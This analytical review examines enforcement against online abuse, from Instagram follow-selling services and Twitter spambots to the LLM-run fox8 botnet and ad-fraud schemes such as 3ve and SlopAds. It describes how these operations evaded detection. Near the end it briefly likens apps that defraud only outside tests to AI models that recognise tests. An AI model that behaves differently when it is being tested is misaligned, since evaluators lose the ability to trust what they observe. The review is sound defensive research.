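The services reacted less to blocked likes. Hublaagram took about three weeks to cut its likes, perhaps because its operators first had to write software to detect the blocks. The others did not react during the six-week trial, even though likes made up 64% of Boostgram's actions. Boostgram's customers probably lost little when likes were blocked, which may explain why the service did not react. When a Boostgram honeypot followed somebody, that person followed back 10% to 12% of the time, but a like brought a new follower at most 0.2% of the time. Hublaagram, by contrast, earned most of its money from selling likes.

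No service reacted to delayed removal in either trial. When Instagram switched from delayed removal to blocking in the larger trial, Boostgram again cut its follows to the threshold.

For several more months, Instagram kept blocking likes and removing follows after a delay. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks that the blocking did not cover. One used a large set of proxies, intermediary computers that hide where traffic comes from.

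DeKoven and colleagues conclude that blocking quickly provokes adaptation and that delayed removal is the better long-term strategy. But Hublaagram, the largest service in the study, could not keep producing likes that escaped the blocks. After a few months it listed all its products as "out of stock" and stopped taking payments. The researchers do not report whether it later reopened.

### Did the services fail to notice delayed removal?

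DeKoven and colleagues attribute the lack of reaction to a lack of feedback. The service's software can detect a blocked follow immediately, but it has to check again later to notice that a follow disappeared after a day.

This is plausible, but the reciprocity services may also have had little reason to care, because their customers wanted strangers to follow them back and many did not want to keep following the strangers. The services sold automatic unfollowing, which made up 25% of the actions of Instalex and Instazood and 17% of Boostgram's.

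Suppose a Boostgram customer's account makes 100 follows above the threshold, and 12 people follow back within a day. Instagram then removes the 100 follows. The customer may still keep the 12 new followers, and no longer has to unfollow those 100 accounts. Blocking the 100 follows would have prevented all 12. Delayed removal doesn't undo the follows made in return, although DeKoven and colleagues write that it cleans up the customer's follows "as if they never happened". How much this matters depends on how quickly people follow back, which the study does not report.

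Hublaagram is a better test because it delivered follows directly to its customers, using other customers' accounts. Delayed removal took away the product itself, and Hublaagram still did not react. However, it had less reason to watch follows closely than likes.

Customers might eventually notice that their followers keep disappearing. The six-week trial applied delayed removal to only a tenth of accounts, so a service could have mistaken any complaints for ordinary dissatisfaction. The larger trial applied it for only a week, which is too short to rule out a slow reaction. Hublaagram took three weeks to react even to blocked likes, which are easier to notice.

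In the months after the trials, Instalex and Instazood moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was still using delayed removal. Either they hadn't noticed the removals or they didn't mind them.

### Which countermeasures lasted on Facebook

In *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (2017), Farooqi, Zaffar and colleagues had already tested a sequence of countermeasures with Facebook. The collusion networks they studied made their members' accounts like one another's posts. They did this without needing passwords, by using access tokens, which are codes that let an app act on somebody's account. The networks obtained tokens for popular apps with weak security settings.

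Voelker, who also worked on the Instagram experiment, says in *Fake 'Likes' and Targeting Collusion Networks*, a 2020 commentary on the research, that more than a million people took part in the collusion networks. He explains that Facebook could not simply shut down the accounts or the apps, because the accounts belonged to legitimate users and the apps had millions of other users.

Facebook first limited how many actions an account could perform with a token, and later cancelled all newly identified tokens every day. The networks adapted to each measure and kept operating. Facebook then limited activity by internet address and by autonomous system, which Voelker says undermined nearly all of the networks' activity.

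The networks could probably replace tokens easily, because members who wanted more likes had a reason to supply new ones. New internet addresses usually cost money. If so, the measures that lasted targeted something expensive to replace, as the switching condition predicts. But Facebook applied the measures in sequence, so the earlier ones may have weakened the networks before the limits on addresses began.

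The Instagram results suggest that network-based limits may eventually stop working. The services escaped blocking by moving to other networks, although Hublaagram could not keep this up. Such limits work only while adversaries cannot afford enough new addresses.

CBS News reported that Facebook no longer saw the activity that Farooqi and colleagues had described but was looking into techniques that used smaller volumes. That could mean the networks had disappeared, or that some had learned to stay below the limits. The earlier limits had been too loose. Farooqi (2021) writes in *A measurement-driven approach towards understanding and detecting abuse of third-party apps* that those limits let attackers generate a high volume of abuse undetected.

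### When delay is worth the cost

Delayed removal allows some harm now to keep the adversary from adapting. A simple model shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose an adversary attempts the same amount of abuse every day for H days. Blocking stops all of the abuse for the first T days, until the adversary finds a way around the block. Delayed removal goes unnoticed throughout, but a share u of each item's harm happens before the platform removes the item.

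If each day's abuse would do one unit of harm without enforcement, the total harm is:

- blocking: H − T
- delayed removal: uH

Delayed removal is better when:

u < 1 − T/H

If blocking works for three weeks out of twelve, delay is better as long as less than three quarters of the harm happens before removal. The model favours delay because it assumes that the adversary never notices the delay and that blocking eventually fails completely.

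The value of u varies widely between kinds of abuse. A fake follower may mislead people for months, so removing it after a day prevents most of the harm. A follow that exists only to attract a stranger's attention may succeed within hours. A phishing message can do all its damage as soon as somebody enters a password. Delayed removal therefore seems better suited to Hublaagram's follows than to Boostgram's, even though neither service reacted to it.

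Security teams face a similar choice when they find an organised campaign. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, writes in *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2018) that his team will probably wait while it is still learning about a campaign, because acting early might tip off the people behind it. The team acts quickly against amateurs, since it can find them again, and immediately if somebody may be in physical danger. Investigators of the ad-fraud network 3ve also worked in secret before acting.

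Delaying removal can leave a lot of abuse in place. In August 2017 Facebook discovered a set of pages and accounts that originated in Iran and used false identities. It removed them a year later, when about 813,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages. The company expanded its investigation only in July 2018, so we can't assume that it waited the whole year for strategic reasons.

Delayed removal also makes mistakes harder to find. DeKoven and colleagues received only a handful of complaints from legitimate users and corrected those cases. But a legitimate user whose follow disappears a day later may never notice, so a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that false positives are rare under delayed removal than under blocking.

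In November 2018, a few weeks after DeKoven and colleagues presented their study, Instagram publicly announced that it would remove inauthentic likes, follows and comments, as Paper's *Instagram Is Cracking Down on Fake Followers* (2018) reported. It also said it would tell customers of the services generating this activity to change their passwords, according to Fortune (2018), and might limit features for those who kept using them. A new password locks the service out of the account, so the warning could work even if the service knew about it, as long as the customer followed it.

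The market for fake engagement survived. *DarkGram* (2024) examined 68 Telegram channels that advertised fake engagement for 57 platforms, including Instagram. *Influencer Cartels* (2024) documents Instagram groups whose members trade likes and comments by hand, which leaves no automated logins to detect. These groups may be an adaptation to enforcement against automated services, but they could also have grown independently. Neither study followed the sellers from 2018 to find out.

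## Twitter spambots: which accounts were suspended and which survived

The Instagram experiment followed services as they reacted to enforcement. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) ran a simpler test on Twitter (now X). They collected accounts they had identified as spambots, automated accounts that spread unwanted or deceptive messages. Years after most were created, they checked which ones Twitter had suspended.

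Twitter suspended 99% of the accounts in a group that posted scam links, but at most 4.6% of the accounts in each of three groups of "social spambots", which resembled ordinary users.

### How the researchers found the spambots

Some spambots were easy to collect. In April 2013 the team bought 3,351 fake followers from three online shops. Another group of 100 accounts tagged people in tweets and urged them to claim a cash prize through a scam link. The team also reused 1,000 spam accounts from an earlier study.

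The social spambots took more work to create. During a mayoral election in Rome, one of the runners-up hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers. The accounts posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and some real people tried to start conversations with them. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted him within minutes.

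A second group, of nearly 3,500 accounts, spent months promoting Talnts, an app for hiring artists. A third group, of about 465 accounts, posted links to Amazon products between harmless tweets.

To label these groups, the researchers started with every account that had shown the suspicious behavior, such as retweeting the candidate, and compared each one with all the others. They judged about half of the candidate's retweeters to be spambots, along with 94.5% of the accounts that used the app's hashtag and 89% of those that posted the suspicious Amazon links.

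Comparing accounts exposes behavior that could look innocent in a single account. Someone who always retweets a politician within minutes may be a keen supporter with notifications turned on, but that explanation is much less plausible when almost 1,000 accounts do so every time. The firm could make each profile look real, but it could not hide that the accounts shared a task without giving up some of the retweets the client was paying for.

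For comparison, the team sent Twitter users a simple question and kept the 3,474 accounts that answered as genuine.

### What Twitter suspended

| Group | Accounts | Average year of creation | Suspended | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam-link spambots | 100 | 2014 | 99% | 1% |
| Purchased fake followers | 3,351 | 2012 | 73.5% | 25.4% |
| Spambots from the earlier study | 1,000 | 2009 | 8.6% | 88.9% |
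| Rome retweeters | 994 | 2012 | 4.6% | 95.2% |
| App promoters | 3,457 | 2014 | 3.8% | 96.1% |
| Amazon link posters | 467 | 2011 | 0% | 99.6% |
| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | 2011 | 0.1% | 96.5% |

The owners had deleted the remaining accounts themselves. The Amazon spambots survived at a higher rate than real people's accounts, because people sometimes deleted theirs and spambot operators almost never did.

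Twitter had suspended only 8.6% of the spambots from the earlier study, even though the researchers considered these accounts so easy to recognise that they used some of them to check whether their human judges were competent. This doesn't fit well with the obvious interpretation that Twitter suspended the accounts that were easy to detect.

Twitter may also have given priority to more harmful accounts. Scam links cost people money, while a politician's paid retweets may not have seemed worth a suspension. But harm can't be the whole explanation, because Twitter also suspended nearly three quarters of the fake followers, which probably do less damage than scam links.

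The percentages are also less precise than they look. Accounts in one group often share an operator, so Twitter may have removed most of the 100 scam accounts in a single action. It is safer to treat the table as six cases than as more than 9,000 independent accounts.

### What people and detectors missed

Cresci and colleagues next paid 247 people on a crowdsourcing site to classify accounts one at a time. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided its classification. The workers recognised 91% of the traditional spambots (here, accounts that posted job offers) and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the social spambots.

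The judges did especially badly on the Rome accounts. They labelled 8% of these as spambots, and also 8% of the genuine accounts, so they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. They recognised about half of the Amazon spambots. They were paid only two cents per account, so more careful judges might have done better.

The team also tested five academic detectors on the Rome and Amazon groups, each mixed with an equal number of genuine accounts. The table shows recall.

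| Method | What it examines | Rome | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | One account at a time | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot? | One account at a time | 21% | 95% |
| Classifier from 2013 | One account at a time | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering, mainly by text | Groups | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | Groups | 94% | 94% |
| "Digital DNA" | Groups | 97% | 86% |

(The precision figures reported for BotOrNot? are inconsistent with a test set that is half spambots, so recall is the safer comparison.)

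Digital DNA, which the same researchers had developed, writes each account's activity as a string of letters, for example O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then looks for long stretches that many accounts share. If people chose among three actions at random, two accounts would have about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of matching over a given stretch of 20 actions. Matches are much more common in practice because people have habits, such as retweeting many times in a row, but accounts that run on the same script still stand out.

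The text-based clustering looked at groups of accounts but still did badly, because the spambots mostly posted the same sort of text as everyone else.

The group methods were the best at finding the social spambots, but they also had an advantage in this test. They look for accounts that behave alike, and the researchers had labelled the social spambots in the same way. The researchers might not have labelled a spambot that behaved differently from the rest of its group. They also had to replace part of the second clustering method, because the original version put every account in one cluster.

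The Amazon group shows that how easy accounts are to detect depends on who is looking. BotOrNot?, a free public tool, detected 95% of these accounts, but Twitter suspended none. Twitter may have lacked a suitable detector, or it may have set its detector's threshold high to avoid suspending genuine users.

### What a survival table can prove

The suspensions are good evidence of uneven enforcement, and uneven enforcement produces selection. Consider only the fake followers and the social spambots. Before the suspensions, social spambots made up 59% of these accounts, and afterwards they made up 84%, although no account had changed. (The proportions reflect what the researchers collected, not Twitter as a whole.)

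Crude and careful spambots seem to have existed side by side on Twitter, as they did in email. Cresci and colleagues describe spambots that "evolve" to evade detection, and they call social spambots a new wave, but their data do not show one kind replacing another. The Amazon social spambots were created in 2011 on average, earlier than the fake followers and the scam-link accounts. Creation dates are an imperfect guide, though, because operators can buy or repurpose old accounts.

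The researchers compared different operators with different aims. A firm that sells election publicity needs accounts that look like voters whether or not Twitter suspends anybody, while a seller of fake followers mainly needs many cheap accounts. To show adaptation, the researchers would have had to follow an operator that lost accounts to suspension and see what it built next.

The sample also leaves out any accounts that Twitter had suspended before the researchers found them. Suppose the Rome firm began with 2,000 accounts and lost half of them to suspension before the campaign. The table would look the same, but Twitter's enforcement would have been far more effective than the table shows.

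### The dispute over bot benchmarks

Other researchers question whether outsiders can reliably identify bots. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer (formerly BotOrNot?). They recorded its daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Many were clear cases, such as members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament and self-declared bots.

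The problem they found comes largely from the low share of bots on Twitter. They assumed that 15% of accounts were bots and used a threshold of 0.76, taken from a published study. At that threshold, Botometer had a recall of 20%, and 41% of the accounts it flagged belonged to people. Out of 1,000 accounts, that works out as follows:

- 150 are bots, of which Botometer flags 30
- 850 are people, of which Botometer flags about 21

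A false positive rate of 2.5% therefore produces almost as many wrong labels as right ones. If 5% of accounts were bots, the upper limit Twitter itself gave, about 70% of the accounts flagged at the same error rates would belong to people.

Scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots in the largest group crossed the threshold at least once, so a study's bot count could depend on the day it collected its data.

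Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked the 27 politicians that Botometer had wrongly flagged and found only one who might qualify, because her Facebook posts appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted. This answers the objection well, although they tested version 3 of Botometer and acknowledge that version 4 performs better.

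Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, criticised the datasets that researchers use to train and test bot detectors, including the 2017 spambot collection. They found that checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" could separate that collection's bots from its people with 98% accuracy.

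The team had found its genuine accounts through a project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes and asked them for more information. A detector could therefore get a nearly perfect score on this dataset by learning who had tweeted about earthquakes.

Other datasets had similar problems. In one, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. Hays and colleagues also trained a classifier on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. In seven of the ten tests, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on bots and on people, was between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. It did better on the other three datasets, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

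Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, replied that some bias is unavoidable. Bots come in botnets, groups of accounts that are run by one operator and naturally share features. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, because some remain undiscovered. They also objected that Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labelled individual accounts but criticised the whole field, including methods that look for groups.

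The second objection is fair. The first explains why the bots in a dataset look alike, but not why the word "earthquake" identified the people. That bias came from a choice about whom to contact. And if each botnet has its own peculiarities, a detector trained on known botnets may miss the next one, which is the critics' main practical point.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Cresci, Yang and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near" solved, and Hays and colleagues say researchers in the field don't consider it solved.

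The criticism weakens the suspension results only slightly, since Twitter made the suspensions and no academic classifier was involved. It does weaken the comparison with genuine accounts, because people who tweet about an earthquake and then answer a stranger's question are not typical users. The 0.1% suspension rate may therefore understate how often Twitter suspended real people.

### A botnet that gave itself away

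The undiscovered botnets matter even more when a language model writes the posts. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests. Some operators apparently posted whatever ChatGPT produced, including its refusals.

The search found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to be people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of these sites. They named the botnet "fox8" after one of the sites. It mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

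Every account in this sample had posted the phrase at least once. If the same operator ran other accounts that never posted a refusal, the search could not have found them. Suppose each post has a probability q of giving the account away. The chance that an account with n posts gives itself away at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An account with 150 posts, about the fox8 average, has a 14% chance of including at least one giveaway post if one post in 1,000 is a giveaway, and a 1.5% chance if one in 10,000 is. A search for giveaways may never find an operator who checks posts before they go out. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" and expect other operators to be more careful.

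The same bias affects what we can learn about the botnet's content. In 81% of the giveaway posts, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful. Harmful requests are the most likely to produce a refusal, so this does not mean that 81% of all the botnet's posts were harmful.

Botometer's recall on the fox8 accounts was close to zero. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text separated fox8 from human accounts fairly well when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's posts. But when they tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815. They examined the 250 with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Some of the 250 had posted just one or two very short messages, and "thank you" and "amen" both scored above the threshold.

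As a group, the fox8 accounts were much easier to recognise. They followed one another, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two other accounts from the same search. According to Cresci, Yang and colleagues, the study led to the removal of accounts it had identified. If so, the accounts removed were again those of a careless operator.

### How well detectors now find AI-run accounts

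Recent detectors do extremely well on the fox8 dataset, but this may be due more to the dataset than to the detectors. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile information, activity patterns and signs of AI-written text, and classified 98.5% of fox8 accounts correctly. Profile information alone gave the same accuracy. On a second dataset, a simulated AI botnet called BotSim-24, profile information alone reached 99%, compared with 97.5% for the full system.

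A detector can tell the fox8 bots from the human accounts without learning anything general about AI-run accounts, because the bots often mention cryptocurrency in their profiles and the human accounts come from older datasets collected for other purposes. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns more broadly that overlap between training and test data can inflate bot-detection scores.

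Six older detectors classified no more than 60% of accounts correctly on the simulated botnet. Another older method classified 97% correctly, so age alone doesn't explain the failures.

The test in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) is more demanding because the detectors were trained on different data. The researchers had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, trained detectors on the results and tested them on fox8. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-written post higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

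On single fox8 posts, existing detectors had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.62, and the best new one reached 0.72. When the researchers averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, the best AUC rose to 0.99. Averaging helps because chance errors on individual posts tend to cancel out. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread and posts are independent, the AUC for n posts is:

AUCₙ = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

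Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one post gives an AUC of 0.72, 20 posts should give about 0.995. The measured value was about 0.97, probably because posts from one account resemble each other and so provide less independent evidence.

A bot that posts rarely gives a detector much less to average. Detection was also harder when a larger model wrote the text or when the model had seen examples of the user's past conversations. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that fox8 predates today's more capable models and contains bots that were relatively easy to spot, so a detector that does well on it may struggle on current platforms. An AUC of 0.99 therefore doesn't measure the share of AI-run accounts that are caught today.

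One response is to rely on signals that a language model cannot rewrite. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found that a classifier based on an account's text performed substantially worse after a language model rewrote that text, and examined how much the account's history could make up for the loss. But operators can buy old accounts on a grey market. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, although nobody established whether the operator had bought them.

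Group detection should hold up better, because accounts with a common purpose still have to serve it. However, *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that language models make it easy to avoid the most obvious signs of coordination, such as many accounts posting the same content at once. Operators would still lose money by giving up the shared action that a client is paying for, such as the retweets in Rome, so detectors that look for this action are probably harder to evade than those that look for similar text.

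The suspension study relied on Twitter's data service, which reported whether each account was active, deleted or suspended. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, so outsiders now have less opportunity to find out which accounts are suspended and which survive.

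## Ad fraud: the 3ve network, seller lists and apps that defraud selectively

Ad fraud is harder for outsiders to study than Twitter's account suspensions, which researchers could look up, because most of the records belong to advertising platforms and to companies that sell fraud detection. Those companies publish detailed accounts of the schemes they find, but they can't describe those they miss, and they benefit when advertisers worry about fraud.

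### How fake views earn money

When somebody opens a web page with space for an ad, software offers that space in an automated auction while the page loads. The offer, called a bid request, usually describes the site and the visitor. Programs bid for advertisers, the winner's ad appears, and the winner pays for the view. The site's owner and the companies that run the auction share the money. A fraudster can therefore earn money by sending bots to a page, and more by passing the page off as part of a well-known site.

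The ad industry calls ad views that should not count "invalid traffic" and divides them into two classes. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines general invalid traffic as what routine filters catch, for example by checking lists of known bots and data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis or a lot of human work to identify. It includes bots on hijacked home computers and pages that misrepresent which site they belong to.

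The Council accredits companies that measure advertising. They must filter general invalid traffic to be accredited, but the Council only "strongly encourages" them to look for sophisticated invalid traffic. This comes close to making it an industry rule to enforce against what is easiest to detect. The practical reason is that an auditor can easily check whether a company applies a list.

The classes group invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect, not by harm or intent, so a search engine's harmless crawler and a crude fraud bot can both be general invalid traffic. The Council also expects some sophisticated traffic to become general as industry lists improve, so the sophisticated share could fall because the lists got better, even if fraud did not decline.

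### How 3ve grew

3ve (pronounced "Eve") is the best-documented ad-fraud network. The main source on it is *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google, which runs a large advertising business, and White Ops (now called HUMAN), which sells fraud detection.

White Ops' records of 3ve's early bots go back to 2015. The two companies noticed the network while investigating another operation and took it for an ordinary, low-volume scheme. In 2017 it grew to billions of bid requests a day.

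Google and White Ops estimated that 3ve generated between 3 billion and 12 billion or more bid requests a day at its peak. The lower figure is what a single buying platform may have received, while the higher one covers the whole chain of companies that resell ad space and so may count some space more than once. A Google product manager told AdExchanger, a trade publication, that 3ve accounted for 1% to 2% of all bid requests.

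A bid request is only an offer, so these figures don't show how much advertisers paid. HUMAN would benefit from a large estimate, but it warns that any attempt to work out 3ve's revenue afterwards would be significantly inaccurate, partly because people were using the infected computers at the same time as the bots.

3ve consisted of three connected operations:

| Operation | Where the bots ran | Internet addresses they appeared to use |
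|---|---|---|
| 3ve.1 | Data centres | Infected home computers and 200,000 to 500,000 hijacked corporate addresses |
| 3ve.2 | Up to 700,000 infected computers at a time | The computers' own |
| 3ve.3 | Data centres | 15,000 to 20,000 addresses in other data centres |

(*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an academic paper on ad fraud, gives a figure of 1.7 million infected computers, which may be a cumulative total.)

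The third operation was the easiest to detect, because real people rarely browse from data centres. It was also efficient, since data centres have far more bandwidth than home computers. The network was running easily detected and hard-to-detect forms of the same fraud at once. This is consistent with the switching condition, because an operator with enough resources for both has no reason to give up the easily detected form while it still makes money.

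### Did the operators adapt to blacklisting?

According to Google and White Ops, 3ve kept growing even after companies blacklisted its traffic. This growth isn't proof of adaptation, because a blacklist of addresses would have failed against 3ve.2 even if its operators had never reacted.

About a third of 3ve.2's addresses changed every four weeks. Internet providers reassigned some of them, some owners cleaned their computers, and the malware infected new ones. If the rate was steady and no address came back, the share of the operation that a blacklist still covered after t weeks would be:

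(2/3)^(t/4)

That is 67% after four weeks and 30% after twelve. Some of the blacklisted addresses would have passed to people unconnected to 3ve, so over time the list would have caught less fraud and more legitimate users.

The hijacked corporate addresses in 3ve.1 are better evidence. In March 2017 the operators began taking over addresses from defunct networks. In August they adopted a more complicated arrangement that let them replace blocked addresses faster. At the end of the year they began impersonating networks that were still in use. This took advantage of defenders' reluctance to cause false positives, because blocking a whole network would also have blocked its legitimate users.

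A selection effect can't easily explain this sequence, because investigators followed one operation through all three stages and each change made blocking less effective. But there was no comparison group, and Google and White Ops were inferring a motive when they described the operators as "apparently frustrated by blocking".

The two companies also noticed that 3ve's code changed quickly after each spike in its activity. The operators may have changed it because they expected a spike to attract attention. But they also routinely tested different versions of their software, which could explain the changes. The report gives neither the dates nor the number of spikes, so this is weak evidence on its own.

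3ve.2's software stopped White Ops' measurement code from loading on the pages the bots visited, which leaves much less doubt that the operators were working against particular detectors.

### Why investigators kept quiet

At first the investigators couldn't get 3ve's malware to run. It checked for security software and other signs of an analyst's computer, and stayed inactive if it found any. It also carried out fraud only in certain places and on certain internet providers. Google and White Ops worked this out with help from two security companies, Proofpoint and Malwarebytes.

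Google and White Ops then had to watch the network working normally to learn how its parts fitted together. Blocking each part as they found it would have given the operators immediate feedback and time to rebuild. The two companies therefore let the operators think they had gone unnoticed, and secretly assembled a group that included 15 other major companies. The reasoning is similar to that behind delayed removal on Instagram, except that these investigators were preparing to shut everything down at once.

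It is unclear who lost money while the FBI built its case against 3ve. AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators* reports that the network "ran unchecked" during that time, but Google and White Ops say they used countermeasures to protect their customers. Both accounts could be largely true if the two companies quietly filtered the traffic for their own customers while other advertisers kept paying for it.

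In late 2018, law enforcement and the companies disabled the servers and other infrastructure that 3ve used, and the US Department of Justice announced criminal charges. Google (2018) reports that bid requests fell close to zero within 18 hours.

The published graph covers only 3ve.2 over a few days. The speed of the fall makes it very likely that the takedown caused it, but the graph can't show whether other fraudsters took over the business or whether total ad fraud fell. Google and White Ops hoped the charges would deter others, but they give no evidence of whether this happened.

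The operators could replace the addresses they lost to blacklisting, but the takedown removed the bots' control servers everywhere at once, so the operators had no working part of the network to fall back on.

### Lists of authorised sellers

3ve earned much of its money by counterfeiting more than 10,000 websites. An infected computer loaded a nearly empty page containing an ad, and the bid request gave the name of a respected publisher, which the advertiser's program could not verify.

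The industry responded with ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. If a newspaper lists sellers A and B, and seller C offers space on the newspaper's site, a buyer can reject the offer. The check doesn't require anyone to judge whether the visitor is a person, so it works equally well against crude bots and convincing ones.

IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, took about six months to turn the idea into a public standard. Many publishers adopted it in late 2017, and more than 500,000 sites had a list by November 2018.

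Google and White Ops compared 3ve's bid requests from early 2018 with these lists. Sellers that the site had not authorised made 80.3% of the requests. Authorised sellers made 19.6%, either directly or through intermediaries. The two companies conclude that ads.txt would have blocked over 80% of what 3ve was selling if everyone had enforced it.

That estimate assumes 3ve would have kept making the same requests, but enforcement would have given its operators a reason to change them. A seeded test that uses old examples has the same weakness. The breakdown also has no category for sites without a seller list, although 3ve was reportedly moving to such sites.

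Months after many publishers had posted their lists, most of 3ve's requests would still have failed a simple check. The operators probably kept sending them because enough buyers were not checking.

Some of the authorised requests may have come from bots that visited real websites. Fraudsters can sell such visits to site owners who want a bigger audience, and Google and White Ops saw signs of this in all three operations. The seller is then genuine and passes the check, although the visitor is fake. A dishonest company can also persuade a publisher to add it to the seller list.

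#### Where the fraud went next

White Ops' chief technology officer told AdExchanger that ads.txt forced 3ve to imitate smaller, less recognisable sites. AdExchanger also reports "some evidence" that 3ve moved to mobile apps, where ads.txt did not yet work. Google and White Ops describe 3ve.1 switching from imitating desktop browsers to imitating phones and apps, but do not say when it switched or attribute the change to ads.txt. Some people in the industry suspected that 3ve had moved to internet-connected televisions, but there was no evidence of this.

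This is better evidence of displacement than the comparison of card fraud between regions, because the investigators watched the same operation before and after. However, nobody published the share of 3ve's traffic that moved, so we can't tell whether the operators replaced most of what they lost.

Moving to obscure sites probably also made each fake view less valuable. According to AdExchanger, earlier ad fraud had used obscure fake sites, and marketers responded with lists of approved and banned sites. 3ve got around those lists by counterfeiting well-known sites. When ads.txt made that harder, the operators moved back towards the obscure sites that the lists had been designed to exclude. An advertiser who used both the lists and ads.txt would have left the operators with fewer profitable options than one who used either alone.

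AdExchanger credits ads.txt with slowly throttling 3ve. That may be right, but no published record shows 3ve's traffic falling as more sites adopted the standard. In February 2018, 3ve.2 still had roughly 700,000 infected computers.

### Apps that defraud only some of their users

An app that always commits fraud risks being caught by the first person who tests it. *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (Abel, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of Android apps that avoided this by committing fraud only on some phones. The researchers, who work for HUMAN, named the operation SlopAds.

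The operation consisted of 224 apps, which people had downloaded from Google's app store more than 38 million times. The apps opened web pages hidden from the phone's owner, then loaded and clicked ads on them. At its peak, it produced 2.3 billion bid requests a day.

The SlopAds apps first checked how the user had found them. They used an attribution service, which advertisers commonly use to record whether somebody installed an app after clicking an ad. If the user had come through one of the operators' own ads, the app downloaded the software that carried out the fraud. For users who had found the app directly in the store, it performed only the functions in its description.

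App reviewers and security researchers usually install an app directly, so most of them would have seen a SlopAds app behave harmlessly. Repeating the direct install would not have exposed the fraud, whereas every additional post by an account in the fox8 botnet was another chance to detect that account.

Changing how the examiner installs the app makes more difference. If 2% of test installs came through the operators' ads, the fox8 formula gives an 87% chance that at least one of 100 test installs would come through an ad. The chance of seeing the fraud would be lower, because the apps also checked for analysis tools and other signs of a test.

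HUMAN's researchers discovered SlopAds through anomalies in advertising traffic, not by testing apps, and traced the anomalies back to websites that promoted the apps. The operators could hide the fraud from someone examining a phone, but they still had to send bid requests to the auctions to get paid. The firm behind the Rome spambots had the same problem, since its accounts could look human but still had to retweet the candidate.

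#### The price of behaving well

Selective fraud costs the operators money, because they earn nothing from fraud on direct installs. Suppose that a share a of users come through the operators' ads, and that the apps survive for T₁ days if they defraud everyone and T₂ days if they are selective. Ignoring the cost of the ads, being selective is more profitable when:

aT₂ > T₁

If a quarter of users come through ads, the apps have to survive more than four times as long. HUMAN doesn't report the real share, so the 38 million downloads are an upper limit on the number of phones used for fraud, and the true number could be much lower. The trade publication Digiday reports in its *Ad Tech Briefing* that HUMAN also could not say how much the scheme had cost advertisers.

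Trapdoor, an operation that HUMAN (2026) announced in May 2026, had a way to reduce this cost. *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, by Abel, Joye and colleagues, linked it to 455 apps with more than 24 million downloads and a peak of 659 million bid requests a day. A user might install an ordinary-looking app, such as a PDF viewer, directly. That app committed no ad fraud, but showed ads claiming that it needed an update. Anyone who accepted the "update" got a second app, which did commit fraud because the user had come through the operators' ad. The operators could therefore make money from people who had first installed an app directly, while a researcher who did the same would see no ad fraud.

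HUMAN takes the technique's reappearance as a sign that fraudsters have found it reliable. That is plausible, but HUMAN does not identify the same people behind both operations. Trapdoor's operators could have learned the technique from SlopAds, copied it from HUMAN's published report or developed it independently. The clearest sign of persistence is that both groups were still producing new apps while HUMAN was investigating them.

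Some click-fraud apps use a simpler version of the trick. ThaiCERT's *Android Malware Uses AI to Generate Ad Clicks, Spreads via Xiaomi GetApps* (2026) reports that the antivirus company Dr.Web found apps whose makers had published them without harmful code and then added it through updates. An app store could catch these apps by testing each new version, but that would not be enough against SlopAds.

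In all of these cases, a clean test result could mean that the software was harmless or that it had not yet encountered the conditions under which it misbehaves. AI models that recognise tests create a similar difficulty. The evidence on how common apps that defraud selectively are is also poor, because HUMAN found SlopAds through its unusual traffic, and a smaller operation with the same design might never have attracted attention.

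### Ads shown to bots that declared themselves

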